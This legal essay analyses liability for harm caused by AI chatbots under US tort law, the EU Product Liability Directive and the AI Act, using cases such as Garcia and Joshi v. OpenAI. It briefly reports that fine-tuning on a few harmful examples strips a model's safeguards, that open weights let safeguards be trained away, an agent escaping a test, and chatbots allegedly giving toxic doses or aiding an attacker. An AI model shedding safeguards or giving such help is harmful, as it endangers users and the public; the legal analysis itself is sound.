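Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested some of these warnings in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a randomised online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, while other versions highlighted uncertain passages or gave only an implicit answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. A disclaimer that makes people doubt everything would have helped Winters in July but might lead someone else to reject good advice.

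The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some people still followed wrong answers even with the first-person version.

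Both experiments used short, low-stakes tasks, and neither studied long-term use. They suggest that expressing doubt within an answer can change users' behaviour, but no one has shown that the disclaimer under the chat box can.

Newer models have been giving fewer such warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models. This makes Winters's account more believable, although he describes a change over the course of one person's use and the study compared different models.

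### Would Winters have listened?

Winters must prove that an adequate warning would have changed what he did. Many states presume that a user would have read and followed one, so the seller must prove otherwise. Federal judges have declined to apply that presumption under California law. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow lost her claim over an antidepressant because she could not show that a stronger warning would have changed what her husband's doctor prescribed.

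Winters's evidence that he would have heeded a warning is mixed. Relatives and members of his church urged him to get medical care, and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI will ask why a line of text would have persuaded him when they could not. He can answer that he had come to trust ChatGPT more than he trusted them, and that he repeatedly asked it whether it was certain he did not need professional help. A clear instruction from ChatGPT to call a doctor might well have worked. This answer supports a claim about warnings inside the conversation, but gives little support to a claim that the standing warning should have been bigger.

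Parents suing over a child's death may find causation easier to plead. In *Garcia*, the Character A.I. case, Judge Conway found it enough at an early stage that the mother alleged she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. Courts have not adopted any general duty for AI companies, however, according to Mondaq. Whether a developer owes a warning to the victims of a user's crime is a separate dispute. OpenAI denies owing one in the Florida State University litigation, according to Law360.

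The employee's packet of painkillers almost certainly stated the maximum daily dose. If she did not read the packet, a jury may doubt that she would have acted on a warning in a line of grey text.

### When someone else can pass it on

Under the learned intermediary rule, drug companies usually satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient and passes on what matters. The California Supreme Court held in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024) that a patient can still win by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

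The learned intermediary rule lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, which makes sense because doctors have training that patients lack. A consumer chatbot has no such intermediary between it and its user. By relying on its terms of use, OpenAI is in effect trying "to build a learned intermediary out of the plaintiff", as scenarica puts it. That seems right, because accepting the terms does not give the user any training.

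An employer is a more plausible intermediary. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned a company that supplied asbestos to a manufacturer, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can rely on a buyer to warn others if the supplier warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer already understood the specific danger, and if it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. A developer that runs the chat window would struggle to meet this test because it could warn the employee directly at no extra cost. But if another company builds its own medical app on the model, the developer may never communicate with the patients. The developer could then adequately warn the app's maker by stating plainly in the system card how often the model misses emergencies, and the card could be much more useful to the maker than it was to Winters.

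### Too many warnings

A general-purpose AI system can give bad advice about mushrooms, wiring, divorce and thousands of other subjects, and no label could list them all. Courts recognise that long labels have drawbacks. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by leaking propane argued that the label on the cylinders should have contained several more warnings. A federal appeals court rejected his claim, reasoning that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item".

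People also learn to ignore warnings that are usually false alarms. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million web browser warnings. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites.

A chatbot can avoid much of this problem because it can fit the warning to the question. Suppose that in a million conversations about health, 1,000 involve someone who needs urgent care. A standing warning appears in all of them, so it is urgent in one conversation in 1,000. If the system instead warns only when it detects an emergency, catches 90% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other conversations, about one warning in 56 will be right. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% raises that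 to about one in seven, and people are more likely to take those warnings seriously.

Tailored warnings depend on the system recognising the danger, so a model that treats a serious symptom as minor will not warn about it. The complaint cites a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. According to ArentFox Schiff, it failed to recommend urgent care in 51.6% of the emergency cases, and its crisis messages did not appear in 10 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. The firm also cites a randomised Oxford study of more than 1,200 people. Chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers supplied all the details, but people using them chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask. A useful warning might therefore be a question about other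 symptoms.

ArentFox Schiff advises companies to use warnings that users cannot dismiss and that do not fade over time. A developer can do that with a banner, but putting a timely warning in the answers themselves requires training the model or adding a filter. A failure-to-warn claim then becomes hard to distinguish from a design claim. Plaintiffs in states such as Texas have a reason to blur the two, because a warning claim, unlike a design claim, does not require proof of a safer alternative design. Developers will reply that a plaintiff who wants a model to recognise blood clots is asking for a different model and should have to prove that someone could have built it.

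That reply has some force against Winters, whose symptoms were vague and had misled people before. It has much less force against the employee, because a request for a painkiller dose is easy to recognise and the developer could have added "check the packet" to every answer that gives a dose.

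## What does the revised EU Product Liability Directive change?

If the employee worked in the EU, she could skip most of the American argument about whether a chatbot is a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), replaces a 1985 directive and makes companies strictly liable when defective software injures someone. Its examples of software include AI systems. The PLD takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the PLD, except where it gives states a choice.

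### What the 1985 directive left open

The old directive defined a product as "all movables" plus electricity, a definition that appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021). Nobody disputed that this covered software built into a physical object, such as the program that controls a car's brakes. Lawyers disagreed about software sold by itself, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*. A chatbot subscription is software sold by itself.

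Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles whether software is a product by listing it as one. The recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles, add that software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. They also treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Under recital 13, "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and neither are media files, e-books or bare source code.

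### Is a wrong answer information?

The leading case on information is *KRONE*. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a herbal expert's tip to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the expert had meant minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. The reader could still rely on other grounds in national law, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a note in the European Review of Private Law, accepts the result but not all of the court's arguments.

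The employee also followed health advice that contained a wrong number. A developer would argue that its software worked because it delivered text to her screen, and that the text was information.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the most detailed answer to that argument. The institute is independent and its earlier drafts influenced the PLD, but courts don't have to follow its views. It distinguishes content that a system displays from content that it generates, and illustrates the difference by imagining the horseradish recipe on a social media platform. In its view, a platform that shows a user's post unchanged, including the typing error, should be treated like the newspaper. But if the platform's AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the software caused the injury and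 the platform is liable as its manufacturer. The institute also considers the software responsible if most posts give the correct time but the algorithm has wrongly learned to pick the longest time.

This seems the better reading because a chatbot's software is designed to compose answers, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink play no part in working out how long to apply horseradish. On this reading, the employee's wrong dose counts as software behaviour if the assistant composed the figure itself, but as information if the assistant only displayed a pharmacy's page with a misprint.

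Real assistants often search the web and paraphrase what they find, so courts will see many cases in between. The distinction also gives developers a reason to quote sources instead of composing answers. That might help users, who could then see where a figure came from.

The PLD also excludes services, except digital ones that a product needs to work, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. A developer could therefore argue that it provides a service that answers questions, not a product. The European Law Institute would ask who is using the software, a test similar to the difference between driving a car and taking a taxi. It looks at who chose the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who types the input, and who first checks the output. The employee does nearly all of these things with the office assistant, so the assistant is a product under this test. If she had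 called an advice line whose staff consulted a chatbot, the advice line would be providing a service.

Even a service provider may be liable as the manufacturer of software it built for its own use. The institute takes this idea from *Veedfald* (2001), in which a Danish hospital's defective fluid ruined a kidney awaiting transplant. The fluid counted as a product although nobody had sold it. It is uncertain whether the Court of Justice would extend this to software closely integrated with a service.

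### Free software and open models

The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a small model on a public repository is therefore not liable under the directive, even if a company later builds the model into its own product. In that case, the company is liable for the model's defects.

Software can be commercial even when it is free of charge. Under recital 14, the PLD covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chatbot that trains on its users' conversations is therefore covered, even if its code is open source.

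The PLD is less clear about a large company that publishes a model's weights and asks for neither money nor data. The company may be hoping to sell cloud services to the people who adopt the model, and the PLD covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". But recital 14 states that putting open-source software on an open repository does not normally count as supplying it to the market. The company would also have to show that its licence is open, since the recital describes software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on, and many licences for open models forbid certain uses.

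### Whose losses count?

The PLD covers only damage suffered by natural persons, not companies. Article 6 limits that damage to death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Recital 21 describes this as certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment.

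| Loss | Does the PLD cover it? |
|---|---|
| The employee's liver damage | Yes, along with medical costs and lost income |
| Diagnosed depression caused by a companion chatbot | Yes |
| Distress that no doctor would diagnose as an illness | No |
| A laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
| A spreadsheet used for both home and freelance work | No |
| The firm's overwritten invoices | No |
| Savings lost through an assistant's bad investment advice | No |

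The PLD treats the laptop and the spreadsheet differently because it excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but excludes data that have any professional use. According to recital 22, legislators wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The firm cannot recover the accountant's bill under the PLD because it is a company and the invoices were business records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same limit to financial agents. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The PLD will not change that because it makes the seller of an agent liable for harm to people, not for lost money.

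The retired teacher whose household accounts the assistant ruined has a stronger claim. Her records were private, and an accountant's fee for rebuilding them is a cost of restoring corrupted data, which recital 20 expressly includes. She would get nothing if she had a backup she could restore for free. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the PLD also abolishes the €500 that claimants used to bear themselves for property damage. This matters for software, which tends to cause many small losses.

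### Safe in which use?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 30, the test is not "fitness for use", which EU law leaves mainly to the rules on conformity. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, other products people will probably connect to it, relevant safety requirements, and the needs of the intended users.

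The PLD doesn't divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects, so the employee doesn't have to decide which type her wrong dose falls under. She also doesn't have to prove that a safer alternative design existed. According to the European Law Institute, a court can judge the software by how it behaves without examining its code. It remains disputed whether judges may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and only the Court of Justice can settle that.

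Under Recital 46, foreseeable use includes the use that the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the design, and any other use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It is lawful and predictable for an employee to ask an AI office assistant about a sore back, so the developer's description of the product as an office tool would not put the question outside the test.

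It is harder to say what the public may expect in each of those uses. The European Law Institute warns that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable part of software, and that the standard is not absolute safety. The Institute leaves national courts to decide, for instance, whether people may expect an app that checks skin lesions to catch every cancer.

A single level of safety for the whole system would make little sense, because people expect different things when they ask for a limerick than when they ask for a drug dose. A court could instead look at the use that led to the injury and ask how severe the danger was, how easily the developer could have avoided it, and what the developer's marketing led people to believe. The public is entitled to expect that an assistant will not recommend a toxic amount of a common painkiller, since the correct dose is on every packet, but probably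 not that it will diagnose a rare disease from a vague description.

Suppose the assistant recommends a toxic dose only once in every 100,000 answers. The public has no particular rate in mind, so a judge would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect that such answers never occur or only that they are very rare. People accept rare side effects from medicines that a regulator has approved after trials. Nobody has tested and approved the assistant's answers about doses in this way, which is a good reason to be stricter with the assistant.

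Some other parts of the test also favour injured people:

- Warnings cannot make a defective product safe. Under recital 31, a company can't avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice that the assistant can make mistakes would give the developer little protection.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that this behaviour causes, according to recital 32. The developer can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody programmed the answer.
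- Where a product carries an especially high risk, a court may find one unit defective because others in the same production series were. The Court of Justice took this approach to pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* (2015). Every user of a model gets the same weights, so the reasoning would suit a medical AI system well, although an office assistant may not carry enough risk to qualify.

Article 7(3) protects developers by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because the company later released an update. A rival's lower error rate could still help show what people are entitled to expect, but it couldn't prove a defect on its own.

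### From a screenshot to a presumption

The employee can sue the developer as the manufacturer, and also any company that put its own name on the assistant. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify any of these parties in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them or its own supplier within a month of her request.

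She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. A screenshot and her hospital records should be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The judge can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. Court-ordered disclosure is a large change in countries where litigants have had little power to demand each other's documents. The developer can ask for evidence too, such as the rest of her chat history.

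If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the employee shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Recommending a toxic dose in answer to a plain question could reasonably count as one too, but the developer would reply that chatbots make mistakes even when they work normally. As the European Law Institute observes, the malfunction presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do.

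The presumption in Article 10(4) may help her more. It applies if proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove. The court can presume causation on the same basis. The American malfunction doctrine is much narrower in courts that follow *Coates*, which reserve it for products that are lost or destroyed.

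The directive does not define "likely", and the recital indicates only that the standard is lower than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. The developer may also rebut any presumption. A log showing that the employee asked about a different medicine would probably be enough to do so.

Causation could still be a problem, because the assistant only gave her a figure and she decided to take the tablets. The European Law Institute points out that national laws differ on harm that results from a person's own decision. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, as liver damage is of an excessive dose of some painkillers. But the developer can ask the court to reduce her compensation because she was careless, and its best evidence would be that she didn't read the packet.

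### What the developer can plead

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk or state-of-the-art defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew, so a small developer can't rely on the defence by saying it was unaware of a published test.

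The defence probably won't cover ordinary wrong answers. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a reused mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the crack, but the court rejected the defence because everyone knew that reused bottles could crack, even if nobody could tell which one would. An English judge reasoned similarly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), about blood infected with hepatitis C before a reliable test existed. Developers know that models sometimes state false figures with confidence, so their inability to predict a particular one seems similar to the bottler's inability to identify a particular cracked bottle. The defence could still apply to a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen before.

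Member states can withhold this defence. They may keep existing rules that exclude it, such as those Finland and Luxembourg had under the old directive. They may also introduce new rules for specific product categories, if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest such as health. A government could therefore remove the defence for medical chatbots while keeping it for other software.

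Under the old directive, a manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had released the product. The PLD keeps this defence but removes it for software, updates and related services that remain within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. A developer that runs its own chatbot keeps control of it, so the developer is liable if a later update causes the chatbot to give wrong doses.

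The developer is also liable if someone is hurt because it failed to supply an update that safety requires. Recital 51 says the PLD imposes no duty to provide updates, which means that no authority can order one under the PLD, but it doesn't remove this liability. A court may consider the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control, so the developer of a chatbot that it still controls also has to keep up with rising expectations. The position is different for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make them install it.

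Article 15 bars any contract from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, so the caps of $100 or a year's fees in developers' terms of service have no effect on these claims. National law may not cap liability either. Germany's old act capped liability for personal injury at €85 million for all identical products with the same defect, and claims over a model with many millions of users could conceivably have reached that. Victims normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

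### Which law applies on 9 December?

The PLD entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and gave member states two years to implement it. The original text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old rules to those placed before that date, so neither set covered products placed on the market that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

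Germany appears ready. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that parliament had scheduled the final vote for 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German consumers that the rules will cover apps, AI systems and lost data from 9 December.

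Austria is late in implementing the PLD. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that consultation on the draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. An Austrian victim can't rely on the PLD directly against a company, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but Austria's current act defines a product as a tangible thing, and a court is unlikely to read that as covering a chatbot. The victim might have to claim compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

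Even in Germany, the old law continues to govern products that were on the market before 9 December, including when they injure someone years later. This rule is easy to apply to kettles, because the relevant date under EU product law is when each individual kettle was first supplied. An online assistant has no individual units. If the relevant date is instead when the developer first offered that version of the model in the EU, a chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the old law, and the dispute over standalone software will still affect claims by anyone it harms.

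A substantial modification resets the date on which a product counts as released, and recital 40 says an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification. Unless other product safety rules set a different threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. An update that only makes an AI assistant safer does not qualify. Replacing the whole model arguably creates a new product regardless of that test, and since developers do this several times a year, the old law should matter less over time for chatbots. But someone injured in early 2027 will need to know which version gave the answer and when it was released to establish which law applies.

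### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety duties for some AI systems and models. Breaching those duties can help prove a defect, and can create a presumption of one if the duty was mandatory and meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

The most useful duties for victims are those on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure. They include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. A missing log would especially help a victim, because recital 46 expressly applies the presumption to products that lack the logging the law requires. But nobody can breach these duties yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for the rest, mostly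 AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A victim can still argue that people are entitled to expect similar safety now, though the developer will reply that legislators deliberately allowed more time.

The delay makes little difference to the employee, because a general office assistant is not normally a high-risk system. The rules that do apply to her assistant do little to address her injury. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system, which took effect in August 2026, would not have corrected the dose. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but most concern technical documentation and copyright.

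Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to, for example, public health or safety. One wrong dose is not a systemic risk, but if a widely used model's answers regularly included toxic doses, a claimant could fairly argue that its developer had neglected a danger to public health. She would also have to persuade the court that a duty concerning the model counts as a safety requirement for the product built on it.

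Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the code's commitments, under which a developer assigns responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. Breaking the code doesn't trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary. The developer's records of these responsibilities may be more useful to a claimant than the breach itself. They could show which manager was responsible for a known problem and what that manager had learned about it, and a court can order the company to disclose them.

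Complying with the AI Act does not protect the developer from liability either, unless obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. That would rarely happen with a wrong answer.

### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the PLD. It would have given people with fault-based claims access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof. Unlike the PLD, it was not limited to injury and damage to property or private data. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law governs those claims. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of her ethnicity can't use the PLD's presumptions, and neither can the firm with the corrupted accounts.

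EU lawmakers are split over whether to try again, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), which quotes a Green member as saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison supports the PLD, which already covers chargers and software that injure people, better than it supports another law.

A stronger argument concerns AI agents that cause harm before their developer releases them, an issue discussed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Under the PLD, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An experimental agent that escapes from a test and damages someone's computer may well therefore be outside the PLD. A victim could answer that the company had put the agent into service by using it in its own business, but it is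 doubtful whether a test counts as use.

### Britain keeps the older test

The UK left the EU before the PLD existed, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive. The act covers "goods" and electricity and doesn't mention software. The judge in *St Albans*, a contract case, suggested that a program without a disk may not be goods. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of the act in 2025, partly because the act predates the widespread use of digital products and AI.

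British law also judges defect by the safety that people are generally entitled to expect, and English judges have gone further than the Court of Justice in explaining how to apply this test. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a fractured artificial hip, the judge held that a court may consider a product's benefits, and whether a safer design was practicable, when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. A British court that accepted a chatbot as goods could therefore consider what a dose check would have cost. But a British employee would first have to persuade the court that software counts as goods, whereas the PLD expressly covers software. If she failed, she would have to prove that the developer was negligent, without the help of the PLD's presumptions.

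## Who is liable when others build on, misuse or are harmed by the model?

So far the employee has faced one company that both trained the model and sold the assistant, but often two companies divide this work. A software company can build its own product on a developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the product send text to the developer's computers and get answers back. If that product recommends a toxic dose, each company has a reason to blame the other.

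### The part and the finished product

The deployer is easier to sue than the developer. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer of a finished product cannot escape strict liability by tracing the defect to a part that someone else made. The deployer can ask the developer to reimburse it, but the developer's terms will probably cap that claim. The employee never agreed to those terms, so the cap does not limit what the employee can claim.

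Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement covers companies that supply components, as the developer does. A supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product's design, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. A supplier that only sells a sound component is not liable for the buyer's product. The official comments explain that suppliers would otherwise have to learn each customer's business and check its designs.

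In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metal fabricator built a tank for a coffee plant to someone else's specifications, without the safety devices the finished system needed. Hot water overflowed and burned a worker. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the fabricator was not liable, because the tank was not defective in itself and others were responsible for adding the safety devices.

A developer would like courts to treat its model like the tank and leave dose checks and age limits to the deployer. The comparison is fair if a deployer writes a few lines of instructions that turn an ordinary model into a therapist, because the new use creates the danger. It doesn't fit the painkiller dose, where the fault is in the component: a model that gives a toxic figure in reply to a plain question will tend to do so in any product built on it. Most disputes will fall between these two cases, and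 a court will again have to decide what a component sold for no particular use should be fit for.

### Google as a parts supplier

Judge Conway applied section 5 to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character A.I.'s founders had developed a model called LaMDA at Google. Google declined to release it on safety and fairness grounds, and the founders left in 2021 to start their own company. Megan Garcia alleged that the model behind Character A.I. was first built at Google.

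Conway held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She compared that to a case where generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, along with cloud computing without which it "wouldn't be a product". Conway found these allegations enough, at that early stage, to support a claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating the component into the app. She contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), where a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars. The alleged defect in Garcia's case was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell Setzer to read too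 much into its words.

The argument from cloud computing seems the weakest part of this reasoning, because electricity was just as necessary to the app and nobody would sue the power company. It should matter more whether Google helped decide how the model would behave in the app, but the January 2026 settlement left that question unanswered.

Conway also allowed Garcia to claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires both actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. She relied on allegations that Google's own researchers had reported the dangers of its models. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against social media companies because terrorists had used their platforms just as everyone else did. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

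Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, concludes that AI suppliers may be liable when they customise their models and help integrate them. She sensibly suggests that they could make safety tests or content filters a condition of access. But section 5 of the Restatement also gives suppliers a reason to avoid getting involved. A developer whose engineers spend a month making a companion app safer may have participated in its design, a risk it would avoid by only selling access. The Restatement's comments reduce this problem by providing that technical advice about a component is not, by itself, substantial participation.

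### Rented, retrained and downloaded models

Ordinary API access resembles the platform services in *Taamneh* because every customer can get the same model on the same terms, so the developer probably doesn't participate in each customer's design. But the developer keeps control of the model and can still face claims over defects in the model itself. The deployer is responsible for the instructions it wrote, the documents it connected and any filters it switched off.

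Fine-tuning changes the component itself. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker caught his hand in the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the machine was reasonably safe when the factory received it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable change.

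A customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on harmless data also made it somewhat less safe. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on its old customer emails may therefore not realise that it has weakened the model's safeguards.

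The developer does know about this risk, so *Liriano* suggests it should at least warn its customers. The developer can often do more than the machine's manufacturer could, because fine-tuning usually runs on the developer's servers and it can test the new version before anyone uses it. In the EU, a customer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability under the PLD.

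An injured person has a harder case when the model's weights are open. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards by further training, and run the result where the developer can't see it or switch it off. The developer might cite Conway's remark about technology that Google had made public, but that remark doesn't clearly protect a company that distributes weights as part of its business, because the weights are the working component and not just an idea that others can imitate.

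If the unmodified model recommends toxic doses, the injured person can argue that the part was defective from the start. If someone else trained the safeguards away, *Robinson* favours the developer. The plaintiff would have to argue that releasing a dangerous model with easily removable safeguards was itself a design defect, and that the developer should have offered it only through an API. A court would have to weigh what users would lose with API-only access, such as the ability to keep medical records on their own computers and to study how the model works. No American court appears to have decided such a claim, but plaintiffs have a practical reason to bring one, because the person who modified the model may be anonymous or have no money.

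### When the user does the harm

A plaintiff must prove that the defendant's wrong was a cause in fact, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without it. The wrong must also be a proximate cause, meaning that it is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts once tended to treat another person's crime as breaking that connection. They are now more likely to ask whether such a crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

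In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest, and rejected the station's free speech defence. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend.

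Courts have traditionally treated suicide similarly, unless the defendant had custody of the person. Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as custody of its user, but she allowed Garcia's negligence claim because Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions. Sayidali notes that this is a low threshold and that other states may decide differently on the same facts. Judge Seeborg, refusing to pause a federal suit against OpenAI, observed that the risks known to a company may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal.

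### The shotgun that did not fire

The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that before the shooting at Florida State University, ChatGPT identified guns from photographs Phoenix Ikner had uploaded and explained how to use them. Vandana Joshi argues that his conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an imminent attack. She says ChatGPT should have stopped taking part in them and alerted a person who could consider calling the police.

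OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to Fortune (2026). This is partly an argument about causation. Ikner could have read a manual or watched a video instead, so Joshi would struggle to prove that her husband would still be alive if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

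The law makes an exception for harm with more than one sufficient cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway could not avoid liability by arguing that the other fire might have burned it anyway. But both fires were actually burning, whereas a web page that Ikner never opened contributed nothing to the harm. A court would therefore still ask what he would have done without ChatGPT's help.

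The details of the attack add to Joshi's difficulty. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to load the shotgun and turn off its safety mechanism, and that Ikner relied on this when he began the attack. But the shotgun failed to fire and he fetched a handgun from his car, so it is hard to say that the shotgun advice caused the deaths. Joshi would do better to rely on the advice about the handgun and about when and where to find the most people.

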